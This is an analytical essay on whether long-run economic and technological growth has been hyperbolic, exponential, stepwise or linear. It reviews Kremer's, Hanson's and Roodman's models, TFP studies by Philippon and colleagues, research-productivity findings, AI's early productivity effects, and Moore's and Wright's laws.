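Kremer's population series runs from one million BC to 1990. He used Edward Deevey's 1960 article for dates before 10,000 BC and Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's atlas of population history for most later dates. In the simplest case of his model, a population four times as large should grow four times as fast.

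In the few centuries before 1960, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. In 1500 there were 425 million people, and the population grew by 0.25% a year over the next century. By 1900 there were nearly four times as many people, and growth was a little over three times as fast. The match is much looser further back. There were 50 million people in 1000 BC, so the same proportion would give growth of 0.03% a year, but the figure in Kremer's table is 0.14%.

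Kremer used regressions to estimate an exponent, B, that measures how strongly the growth rate depends on population. B equals φ − 1, so any value above zero produces hyperbolic growth, and a value of 1 means the growth rate is proportional to population. Two of his regressions gave estimates of 1.03 and 1.22.

Kremer also ran a test that relies less on ancient population figures. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, so people in one region could no longer copy inventions from another. Under his theory, the regions that started with more people should have moved ahead in both technology and population growth, and he found that they did.

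This is better evidence for the feedback than the long time series, because it needs only a ranking of the regions. But there are only a handful of regions, and the more populous ones were also larger, so they would have had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more varied climates. We also can't use the test to determine which curve progress followed, because if larger populations invent more, the Old World should lead whether its growth rose smoothly or in a few steps.

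### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson thought the record looked more like a few long eras, which he calls growth modes, each with its own steady growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he used the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates of world output, but with different population figures for the time before 10,000 BC.

His simpler model adds up four exponential curves. The fastest-growing one starts too small to notice and eventually outgrows the rest. A second model uses three curves and adds terms for how sharply growth changes from one mode to the next.

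| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest from | Doubling time, blended model | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error was 1.8% for the simple sum and 1.7% for the blended model, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. However, both of Hanson's models have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three, so their closer fit is unsurprising. He also found it hard to say what the 58-year mode was. It seems to be there mainly because the shift from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum of two exponentials.

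Hanson preferred the blended model, in which the transition to industry was still under way in 2000 and growth would keep rising towards a doubling of output every six years. That hasn't happened so far, as world output took nineteen years to double after 2000.

Hanson then asked what a further mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. In the blended model, each new mode doubled output roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as its predecessor. If the next mode sped up industrial growth by the same factor, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This range comes from only three ratios, one of which compares human hunters with the growth of animal brains, though Hanson called it remarkably precise. The timing is much less certain. The simple sum gives dates of 1963, 2032 and 2066, depending on which past mode the present one resembles, and the blended model gives 1976 and 1996, which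 had already passed when he wrote.

### Roodman's random hyperbola

Both Kremer and Hanson treated the ups and downs of history as errors around a curve. But a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, and with it the speed of later growth. David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built this into his model. He set it out in a technical paper, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, and in a plainer companion, Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. In simplified form, his equation is

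growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where y is world output, s is a constant for how much people reinvest in further growth, and δ is a steady gain or loss, such as knowledge that people forget. Because shocks feed into later growth, the same equation can produce very different histories. In a set of twenty simulations that all start from 10,000 BC, one takes off by 3000 BC and others have still not done so by AD 5000.

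Roodman fitted the model to output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. This feedback is weaker than Kremer found but still enough for a singularity. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. In simulations starting from 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047, give or take 16 years, in half of the runs, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

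That last number assumes that the equation is correct, which Roodman doesn't believe. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but the equation fit the past extremely well and still produced an impossible forecast. He concludes that an economy whose growth depends on its own size is unstable and could collapse as well as explode. When he took a simpler version without random shocks and added natural resources that production depletes, output soared and then fell to zero.

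The result also depends on which data are included. Adding Deevey's three estimates for earlier dates and yearly data after 1950 moves the median date to 2060 and implies that humanity, starting a million years ago, had a 98% chance of never taking off. The model fits output per person badly, though this is arguably closer to technology than total output is. Output per person was nearly flat for thousands of years and then shot up, and half of the simulations fitted to it explode by 6600 BC. The smooth acceleration in total output before 1800 is mostly acceleration in population.

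### Where the early figures come from

Ben Garfinkel concluded in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the data behind these curves give very little support to a hyperbola before the Industrial Revolution. He reports that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. McEvedy and Jones implied that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

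Other researchers reused these numbers. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, finds that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for all his population estimates before 1500. DeLong (1998) took his population figures from Kremer, Hanson took most of his output series from DeLong, and Roodman combined McEvedy and Jones with Maddison. These studies analyze much the same data, so their agreement about the distant past is weak evidence that they are right.

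Some of the figures also depend on the theory they are supposed to test. DeLong had no income data for ancient times, so he used the relation between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to estimate earlier incomes from population. He also quadrupled the growth in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods, but made no similar correction for earlier centuries, which makes the recent acceleration look larger. Roodman dropped both steps but filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose along with population.

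A modest error in one population estimate can change whether growth appears to have accelerated. In Kremer's table, the population grows by about 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the true population in AD 1 was 1.5 times as large, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth would have slowed. Roodman cites a database that puts the uncertainty for AD 1 at 75% in either direction.

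He tested for this by raising or lowering all the early figures together, and his median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. That supports the long-run rise in growth, which nobody disputes. But the test doesn't cover cases where one early figure is too high and the next too low, and those errors matter most for the shape of the curve between 10,000 BC and 1500.

### The centuries after AD 200

These series show a long pause in world population growth around the fall of Rome, but no decline. Kremer's table has 190 million people in both AD 200 and 400, 200 million in 600 and 220 million in 800. Growth averaged about 0.12% a year in the last thousand years BC and 0.04% in the first thousand years AD, slower than in any of the previous four millennia. If population had followed a hyperbola, growth would have been faster than in any of those four.

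AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* measures the same slowdown by calculating when output would become infinite if growth in a given period had followed a hyperbola. Growth between AD 0 and 500 implies a date between 1700 and 2000, while growth between 500 and 1000 implies one around 2100.

It is also unclear whether output per person rose or fell between AD 1 and 1000. Maddison estimates that it fell from $467 to $453, in 1990 dollars, while DeLong's method gives a rise from $404 to $494. Maddison's world series has no estimate between those years, so it could not show a collapse and recovery.

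A world total can also hide a regional disaster. England lost about half its people between 1300 and 1450, the period of the Black Death, but in Kremer's table world population falls only from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400. Western Europe could likewise have lost many people and skills after AD 400 without changing the world total much, especially if other regions were growing. The flat stretch therefore counts against the claim that growth has always accelerated, but we can learn almost nothing from it about which techniques people lost.

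### One curve or several eras

Garfinkel's alternative is that growth rates changed in one or a few transitions, such as the Industrial Revolution, with no long trend connecting them. The neatest version is Hanson's series of three exponentials. In another, growth surges after each breakthrough and then slows, as on an S-curve. Garfinkel finds a messier version most likely, in which growth in each era is irregular but stays below a rough upper limit.

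He also examined archaeological estimates, which use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period to infer how many people lived then. These estimates often show isolated bursts of growth in particular regions after farming began, though farmers may also leave more remains per person. Paul Christiano, who defends continuous acceleration here as he does for AI, replied in the comments that he doesn't trust this method when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind.

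Christiano accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he points out that discarding them also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against a hyperbola, the slow growth of the first millennium. The remaining figures show faster growth after 10,000 BC than before, and clear acceleration after 1500, when the data are better. He thinks three exponentials fit the period after 1500 badly, even though they have more adjustable numbers.

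Roodman replied that much of Garfinkel's essay argues against the growth rate being strictly proportional to output, or B = 1, but that any B above zero leads to a singularity. Even so, he thought it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes, partly because of a test of his own model. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, while those since 1990 have been low. If the shocks were independent, as the model assumes, highs and lows would not cluster like this.

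I don't think the existing data can settle whether growth followed a hyperbola or a series of steps. Garfinkel is right that the ancient figures can't establish a hyperbola, but they can't establish steps either. The case for either shape rests mostly on the last five centuries, which contain one great acceleration and one recent slowdown.

The two readings lead to different forecasts. If world output is growing by 3% a year, Roodman's curve, ignoring shocks and the steady term, predicts growth of about 4.4% after output next doubles and 6.4% after the doubling that follows. The curve predicts further acceleration by default, so the slow growth of recent decades is a deviation that needs explaining. People would also have some warning, because each increase in the growth rate comes before a larger one.

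If history is a series of growth modes, growth of 3% could continue for a long time. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that we should then expect slower growth than on a hyperbola while the present mode lasts, but that a much faster mode might begin at some point. Total output would show little sign of the change beforehand. Hanson suggests looking for a small part of the economy already growing at the new speed. His example is scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

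A one-off transition would give no reason to expect another. But a growth-mode model is not necessarily the cautious view, because Hanson's next mode is far more abrupt than anything on Roodman's curve in the near future. Roodman adds that if modes kept arriving on Hanson's pattern, another could follow within days and double output in seconds, which would again amount to a singularity. The human record contains only two transitions, however, so we can't tell whether a third will come. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky calls the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

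### How sudden was the Industrial Revolution?

England has much better records than the ancient world, including centuries of wage data. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses them to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870 without relying on the old worldwide series.

The method used by Bouscasse and colleagues depends on the scarcity of land. When more people work the same fields, each additional worker adds less, so wages fall. Wages rise when the population shrinks, as happened in the Black Death, which killed so many people so quickly that it works almost like an experiment. By comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that a 1% fall in population raises wages by about 0.7%. If wages later rise more than the change in population can explain, workers must have become more productive.

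England's population fell by half between 1300 and 1450 and then recovered, while wages moved in the opposite direction. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so there can have been little lasting progress in between. During the seventeenth century, though, wages and population began to rise together.

In the preferred estimates, productivity growth was zero until about 1600, 2% a decade from then until 1800, and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. Each change raised the growth rate without causing a jump in the level of productivity. Even at the fastest of these rates, productivity would take about 140 years to double, so nobody could have noticed the change from one year to the next.

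The estimated size of the second change depends on how the calculation treats land. A simpler version gives productivity growth of 4% a decade after 1600 and 19% after 1810. Steam power made land less important because coal replaced energy that had come from food, fodder and wood, so a growing population no longer pushed wages down as much. The simpler version counts this as productivity growth, whereas the preferred version treats it as a change in the structure of the economy. The steam engine surely belongs in a broad measure of technology, so I would not rely on the preferred version's lower figure alone.

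The model also assumes that growth changes in steps, so even a steady acceleration would appear as steps. Bouscasse and colleagues used the data to estimate the date of the first break, between 1550 and 1800, but set the second at 1810 in advance. The simple version has a hint of steady acceleration, with growth of 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680, and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810.

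The English estimate of zero productivity growth before 1600 does not rule out Kremer's account either. His population figures imply that productivity rose by about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, or only about 12% over the three centuries. The English estimate is too imprecise to exclude growth that slow.

Other series for England differ a good deal. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow growth in output per person from 1270 onwards. Gregory Clark estimates that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it almost doubled between 1500 and 1850. Robert Allen's figures for farming alone show a rise of 162% over the same period. Clark's result is hard to reconcile with everything else known about the English economy, and he conceded that some of the swings in his series would be inexplicable if they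 were real. The wage and population records better support growth that began around 1600 and sped up over several generations after 1800.

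## Productivity statistics and the cost of new ideas

For the period since the late nineteenth century, researchers can calculate total factor productivity (TFP) from yearly figures for output, working hours and capital (buildings, machines and other equipment). For earlier periods, they have to infer productivity from wages and population. TFP is economists' closest equivalent to a yearly index of technology, and growth theory usually assumes that it rises exponentially.

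### What TFP measures

Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists usually assume that output, Y, depends on capital, K, and hours of work, L, as follows:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here A is TFP, and α (alpha) is often about 0.3, roughly capital's share of national income. In terms of growth rates, this becomes

growth of A = growth of Y − α × (growth of K) − (1−α) × (growth of L)

Suppose that output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours by 1%. With α = 0.3, capital accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.7. The remaining 1.1 points are TFP growth.

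That remainder contains new technology, but also anything else that lets people produce more with the same hours and machines. Robert Solow, who popularized the method in 1957, counted better education as part of the remainder. Employers can also raise TFP by hiring talented people whom they used to exclude, and a recession can lower it by leaving factories half idle. Errors in measuring capital or hours end up in TFP too. So a single year's figure is weak evidence about technology, and even a long trend only partly reflects it.

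### A straight line since the war

Philippon (2022) argued in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity (TFP) grows linearly. He fitted a straight line and an exponential to US data for 1947 to 1983, a period that both fit about equally well, and then extended them to 2019. Actual TFP stayed close to the line and fell well short of the exponential. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, it rose by about 0.0245 a year throughout. That was growth of about 2.5% a year at first, but half that rate once TFP had doubled, around forty years later. On this view, the productivity slowdown happened because the yearly gain stayed the same while TFP rose, so the gain became a smaller percentage of the total.

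A single split of the data could mislead, so Philippon also made forecasts for 23 countries in every year from 1890 to 2019, using only the data up to that point. Each forecast extended the recent trend by ten years, adding either a fixed amount (linear) or a fixed percentage (exponential) each year. The exponential forecasts were worse in every country, with errors 30% to 60% larger on average. For the United States, their errors were 24% larger after ten years and 44% larger after twenty.

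An exponential economy could also look linear by chance. To estimate how often, Philippon (2023), in a revised version of *Additive Growth*, simulated 5,000 exponential 73-year histories with random good and bad years. In just under 2% of them, linear forecasts were more accurate than exponential ones by as much as they are in the real US data. The figure was about 4% among histories in which growth happened to slow in the second half. This is fairly strong evidence against a constant percentage growth rate in the postwar United States.

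The other countries provide weaker evidence about growth at the frontier than their number suggests. Most of them spent the postwar decades catching up, and their growth should slow as they run out of foreign techniques to copy, whatever is happening at the frontier. Growth has not always been linear either. In units of US TFP in 1947, the euro area's yearly gain fell from 0.037 before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards, and Japan's fell from 0.029 to 0.012.

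### The Bayesian comparison

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares the two models with a Bayesian test. Both models let the trend drift over time. Every year, each model produced a probability distribution for US TFP ten years ahead, and the odds later shifted toward the model that had given the actual result a higher probability.

The test started with 90% of the weight on the exponential model. The linear model's weight stayed near 10% until about 1970, then climbed to almost 100%, with a short dip in the 2000s. The data available to Solow, for 1909 to 1949, barely change these weights because the trend changed around 1930. His choice of an exponential model was therefore reasonable at the time.

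Part of the linear model's success could come from how it treats noise. The exponential model treats shocks as percentages, and US shocks became much smaller in percentage terms after the Second World War. That model can therefore be given less weight because it predicts shocks of the wrong size, even if its trend is right. But when Jones and colleagues compared the central forecasts alone, the linear model's mean squared error was still less than half the exponential model's (0.068 against 0.158).

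Compounding makes little difference over ten years, though. At 1.5% a year, a linear forecast gives a gain of 15% and an exponential one 16%. Most of the exponential model's error must therefore come from its estimated growth rate, which is an average that includes earlier years of faster percentage growth. So the test mainly shows that percentage growth has fallen, at roughly the pace a straight line implies. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reject a curve that bends upwards less sharply than an exponential.

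They also examined forecasts of US output per hour from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked for ten-year forecasts since 1992, and from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. After converting these into forecasts of TFP, they found that the linear model was broadly consistent with the survey, and with the Council's forecasts except for an optimistic run from 2017 to 2021. The linear model was also more accurate than the professionals, especially between 2010 and 2020. The match between the model and the forecasts is weaker evidence about what forecasters believe, because someone who expects exponential growth but lowers the rate after every disappointment will produce much the same numbers.

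In data since 1950, the linear model forecast better in 22 of the 23 countries. The exception is Ireland in the paper's text but Greece in its table. In a later version, Jones and colleagues limit their main claim to the United States and call growth there "conditionally additive".

### Straight stretches joined by rare breaks

The straight line that fits postwar US productivity reaches zero in 1906 when extended backwards, so no single straight line can describe the whole past. Philippon therefore looked for dates when the slope changed, using British data up to 1930 and American data after that. He found three changes, near 1650, 1830 and 1930. The growth rates in this table follow from his figures.

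| Period | Yearly gain (TFP in 1930 = 100) | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1550–1650 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1650–1830 | 0.1 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 4.2 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Philippon links the breaks to general-purpose technologies, inventions such as electric power that many industries can build on. The early figures are rough because he derived them from income per person, assuming that working hours never changed. Longer hours may therefore explain some of the growth after 1650. The ninefold increase in 1930 comes partly from switching countries in the data. In the American data alone, the yearly gain rose a little over threefold in the early 1930s.

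Linear growth with rare slope changes is a third possibility between steady progress and acceleration. For about a century, the yearly gain stays the same, so the percentage growth rate slowly falls. Then a new technology raises the yearly gain, and the percentage rate rises before it starts to fall again. Hanson's growth modes also change rarely, but in his account the percentage growth rate stays constant within each mode.

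In Philippon's sketch of a formal model, each year has a 0.5% to 1% chance of a break, so breaks come every 100 to 200 years on average. The new yearly gain is proportional to the level of TFP when the break comes. This is in tension with his conclusion that new ideas add to the stock of knowledge and "do not multiply it", because in his model they do multiply it, though only at the breaks. TFP would grow linearly between breaks but roughly exponentially over many of them.

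The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* finds the twentieth-century evidence compelling but the account of breaks incomplete. The eras have become shorter and the changes in slope larger, which a constant yearly chance of a break doesn't explain. It is also unclear why computers caused no break. In addition, if the breaks are chosen after seeing the data, straight segments can fit almost any smooth curve, including an exponential. The postwar forecasts are better evidence because neither model could be adjusted to fit the outcomes.

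### What a straight line in TFP leaves open

TFP is a ratio of output to a weighted combination of inputs, and it has no natural unit. We could just as well suppose that technology multiplies only labour:

Y = K^α·(B·L)^(1−α)

B then equals A^(1/(1−α)), so when A rises in a straight line from 1 to 1.5 to 2, B curves upward from 1 to 1.8 to 2.7. Philippon tested several versions on US data and found that A is close to linear if better education counts as technology, while B is close to linear if it doesn't. He found no statistical reason to prefer one to the other. The fall in percentage growth is a more robust finding than linearity because it holds for both measures, since B's growth rate is always A's divided by 1−α.

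The figures also miss much of the benefit from new and better goods. Statisticians use prices to compare output between years, and a product that didn't exist last year had no price then. If the figures have always missed about the same share of growth, the shape of the curve is roughly right. If they miss more now than in 1950, true progress may have slowed less than TFP, or not at all. Such corrections can be large, as when DeLong quadrupled measured growth since 1800.

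When TFP grows linearly, incomes grow faster than linearly. Better technology makes investment more profitable, so firms add capital, and each doubling of TFP eventually multiplies output per hour by about 2.7. The annual increase in income keeps getting larger, without limit, even though the percentage growth rate approaches zero. Assuming a constant population, Philippon's linear forecast is that US output will rise by 59% between 2020 and 2060, and his exponential forecast is that it will double.

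### The rising cost of exponential growth

TFP figures don't measure how much work went into the progress. Bloom, Charles Jones (who proposed a φ below 1) and colleagues measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They defined research productivity as a percentage growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers.

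| Case | Years | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Time for productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 years |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 years |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 years |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 9 years |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 11 years |
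| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 21 years |

The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 it took 18 times as much research to maintain that pace. Other ways of counting the industry's research spending put the increase between 8-fold and 26-fold. Yields of four crops, including corn and cotton, grew by around 1.5% a year while research on their seeds rose sharply. When research on pests and weeds is also counted, research productivity falls 12-fold for corn, a smaller drop than with seed research alone, and rises for cotton.

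The trend in medicine is less regular. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but with little more than one by 2006. The figure had been rising in the decade before the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can apparently get easier to find for a while before they get harder.

These results fit Charles Jones's formula for long-run growth, λn/(1−φ). Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and write β (beta) for 1−φ, which gives

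growth rate of technology = growth rate of research effort / β

For the US economy, β is about 3.4, so research effort that grows by 4.3% a year produces TFP growth of about 1.3%. For chips, β is only 0.2, and effort growing by 6.8% produces growth of about 35%. Diminishing returns are therefore much milder in chips than in the economy as a whole, but research productivity in chips still fell fast because companies expanded their research so quickly.

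A smooth exponential can thus hide an exponentially rising cost. Americans would have to double their research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. If effort stopped rising, the growth rate after t years would be

g/(1 + β·g·t)

where g is the growth rate at the start. With g = 1.5% and β = 3.4, growth falls to about 0.75% after twenty years and 0.5% after forty. The yearly gain also shrinks, by roughly 40% in the first twenty years, so progress would be slower than linear. Effort can't outgrow the population forever, because the share of people doing research can't exceed 100%. Bloom and colleagues suggest that a slower rise in effort may already have contributed to the weak productivity growth of recent years.

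### Whether ideas are really getting harder to find

The size of these declines depends on treating constant percentage growth as the normal output of research. Philippon cites Alexey Guzey and others, who objected that each chip researcher now adds far more transistors a year than in the 1970s. Bloom and colleagues concede in their paper that a more accurate title might have been a question about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

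For the whole economy, research productivity has fallen even against a linear benchmark. If TFP has gained the same amount every year since the 1930s while research effort rose 23-fold, each researcher's contribution has fallen 23-fold. A φ of zero produces linear growth only when research effort is constant, so linear growth doesn't show that φ is close to zero, although Philippon and his co-authors suggest it does. With effort up 23-fold and TFP up between fourfold and fivefold, constant yearly gains imply a φ of about −2, again assuming λ = 1.

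A more recent reply, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this link stayed fairly steady. However, the part of firms' growth that patents don't account for declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that the problem lies in markets, where innovative firms now struggle to win customers from established ones.

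Patents are a questionable measure of ideas, since firms can file more of them for legal reasons or split one invention into several. The steady link between patents and productivity makes this less worrying, but a patent covers a product or process, while Bloom and colleagues were studying percentage growth. Both findings could be right if inventions keep coming and each adds a smaller percentage to the economy.

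The dispute matters for what AI could do. EIG, a US think tank, points out that a vast number of AI researchers could overcome the obstacle if it is low output per researcher, but that many of their inventions would go unused if the obstacle lies in markets.

### AI in the national figures

US output per hour rose by 2.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, continuing the stronger growth that began in 2023. However, the investment firm GSFM doubts that AI is making many workers more productive, in its commentary *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026). Employment hardly grew in 2025, while spending on AI infrastructure raised output without needing much labour, so output per hour rose almost automatically.

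Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better test because it subtracts the contribution of capital. RAND divides growth in output per hour into better-qualified labour, more capital per hour and TFP. A boom in data centres can raise capital per hour without raising TFP. John Fernald's TFP series for the San Francisco Fed also corrects for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. Poleg, in *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted*, tracks this series to June 2026 and finds volatile growth with no sustained acceleration.

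That rules out a very large effect but not a modest one. US TFP growth typically varies by about 1.2 percentage points from year to year. If AI permanently added two points to the growth rate, two years of data would probably be enough to notice. If it added half a point, it would take more than twenty years to be confident that the change wasn't chance. Firms may also spend years on software, training and reorganization before their output rises, and much of that spending doesn't count as output. Earlier technologies showed similar delays. Electric light and power came decades before the break around 1930, and Philippon estimates that a forecaster with British data could not have recognized the change of 1830 until about 1850.

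## Performance records of single technologies

TFP averages over everything an economy makes, so it can hide very different trends in individual technologies. To follow one technology, researchers use a performance series, which tracks a single measure over time. Examples are the cost of a watt of solar capacity, the number of transistors on a chip and the energy a battery stores per kilogram.

Most series of this kind keep only the record-setting points. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) defines a technology's long-term trend this way, so that a single company or product generation can't distort it. The processor in a washing machine, for example, has far fewer transistors than the best chip of its year because a washing machine doesn't need more. Including such chips in the series would mix up technical progress with what customers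 choose to buy.

However, a record can never fall, so these series can't show regress. Records tend to rise when more people make attempts, even if methods don't improve. *On the records* (2017) finds that records alone hide much of the underlying structure in marathon running, and the same could be true of technology. Cost series usually give a typical cost for each year, so they can go up as well as down.

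### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, which people now usually give as two years. Researchers use "Moore's law" more broadly for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

C = C₀·e^(−kt)

Wright's law is older. Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built so far doubled:

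C = C₀·P^(−w)

C is the cost per unit, P is cumulative production, and k and w are constants. With w = 0.32, every doubling of P cuts the cost by 20%. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing. Basnet and Magee (2016) point out in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* that Wright studied the manufacture of fixed designs, while Moore compared a succession of new designs.

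The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by 7.2% every year, so Moore's law fits just as well. The forecasts differ only if production stops growing exponentially, as in this example, where yearly production stays constant after year 9.

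| Year | Cumulative production | Cost under Wright's law | Cost under Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 6 | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| 9 | 8 | 51 | 51 |
| 15 | 19 | 39 | 33 |
| 24 | 36 | 32 | 17 |

Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence in 1979. When production grows exponentially, w is k divided by the growth rate of cumulative production. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues checked this relation for 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) and found that it held closely.

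Under Moore's law, future improvement stays exponential however much people produce, but under Wright's law it slows once the market stops growing. If yearly production is constant and w = 0.32, the amount a dollar buys eventually grows roughly as the cube root of time, which is slower than linear growth.

The Second World War provides a rare test of whether costs fall with production experience or with time. Demand for American weapons depended on the war and not on falling prices, and production rose and then fell, so INET Oxford describes it as a useful natural experiment. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) attributes the fall in costs in roughly equal parts to production experience and to a separate time trend. So neither Wright's law, which relates costs to cumulative production, nor Moore's law, which relates them to time, seems to explain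 the whole fall.

Solar power may soon provide another test of Moore's law against Wright's. If solar and wind kept growing at their present rates, they would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's. Both forecasts are so uncertain that even the actual price in 2050 may not show which law is more accurate.

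### How well the trends predict

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas by hindcasting. They fitted each formula to data from before a past date, then checked its forecasts against the later data. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. A formula that combined the two fitted the past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it.

These tests gave Wright's law an advantage by using the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) gave it the same advantage for 51 products and still found that the two laws performed similarly.

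In the study by Nagy and colleagues, the square root of the forecast error, measured in logarithms, grew by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain the growth of errors with a model called a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ (mu) is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock. If costs followed a fixed line, a bad year would have no effect on later years. In a random walk, the next year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. For a forecast τ (tau) years ahead, based on N past yearly changes, the expected squared error is roughly

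σ²·(τ + τ²/N)

where σ (sigma) is the typical size of a shock. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend, which does more damage the further ahead one looks. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, which roughly doubles the squared error.

For example, solar panels had become about 10% cheaper each year, with typical shocks of 15%. Under this model, the median forecast is a price of 37% of its starting level after ten years, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction. After twenty years, the forecast is 14% and the typical error is a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond estimated a probability of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

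In more than 6,000 hindcasts up to twenty years ahead, the errors grew about as the model predicts. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but few of the series were long enough to test this.

These results show that assuming a constant percentage rate of improvement is a good forecasting rule. They are weaker evidence that progress is exponential, because many of the technologies improved slowly and had short records, which makes linear and exponential growth hard to tell apart. Transistors are a much clearer case, since their cost fell by about 40% a year for almost four decades.

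Farmer and Lafond also began with 66 technologies and kept only the 53 that had clearly improved. They dropped crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, among others. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and American nuclear power became two or three times as expensive. Solar capacity, by contrast, became about 2,330 times cheaper per watt between 1956 and 2013.

### Improvement rates in different fields

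Christopher Magee's group at MIT measured performance rather than cost alone. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) studied 28 technological domains, such as storing energy in batteries, each defined by a function and the knowledge people use to achieve it. An exponential curve fitted performance over time well in all 28, including domains where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. Most of the group's 71 measures give performance per dollar or per unit of something else, such as volume, and both kinds improve at similar rates, according to *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017).

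The rates differ greatly between technologies. The yearly rates in this table come from a list in Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, and the other columns are calculated from them. The rates compound continuously, so at 65.1% performance nearly doubles each year.

| Domain | Yearly rate | Doubling time | Gain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical information transmission | 65.1% | 1.1 years | 450,000-fold |
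| Wireless information transmission | 50.4% | 1.4 years | 24,000-fold |
| Computer processors | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 1,400-fold |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3% | 2.4 years | 350-fold |
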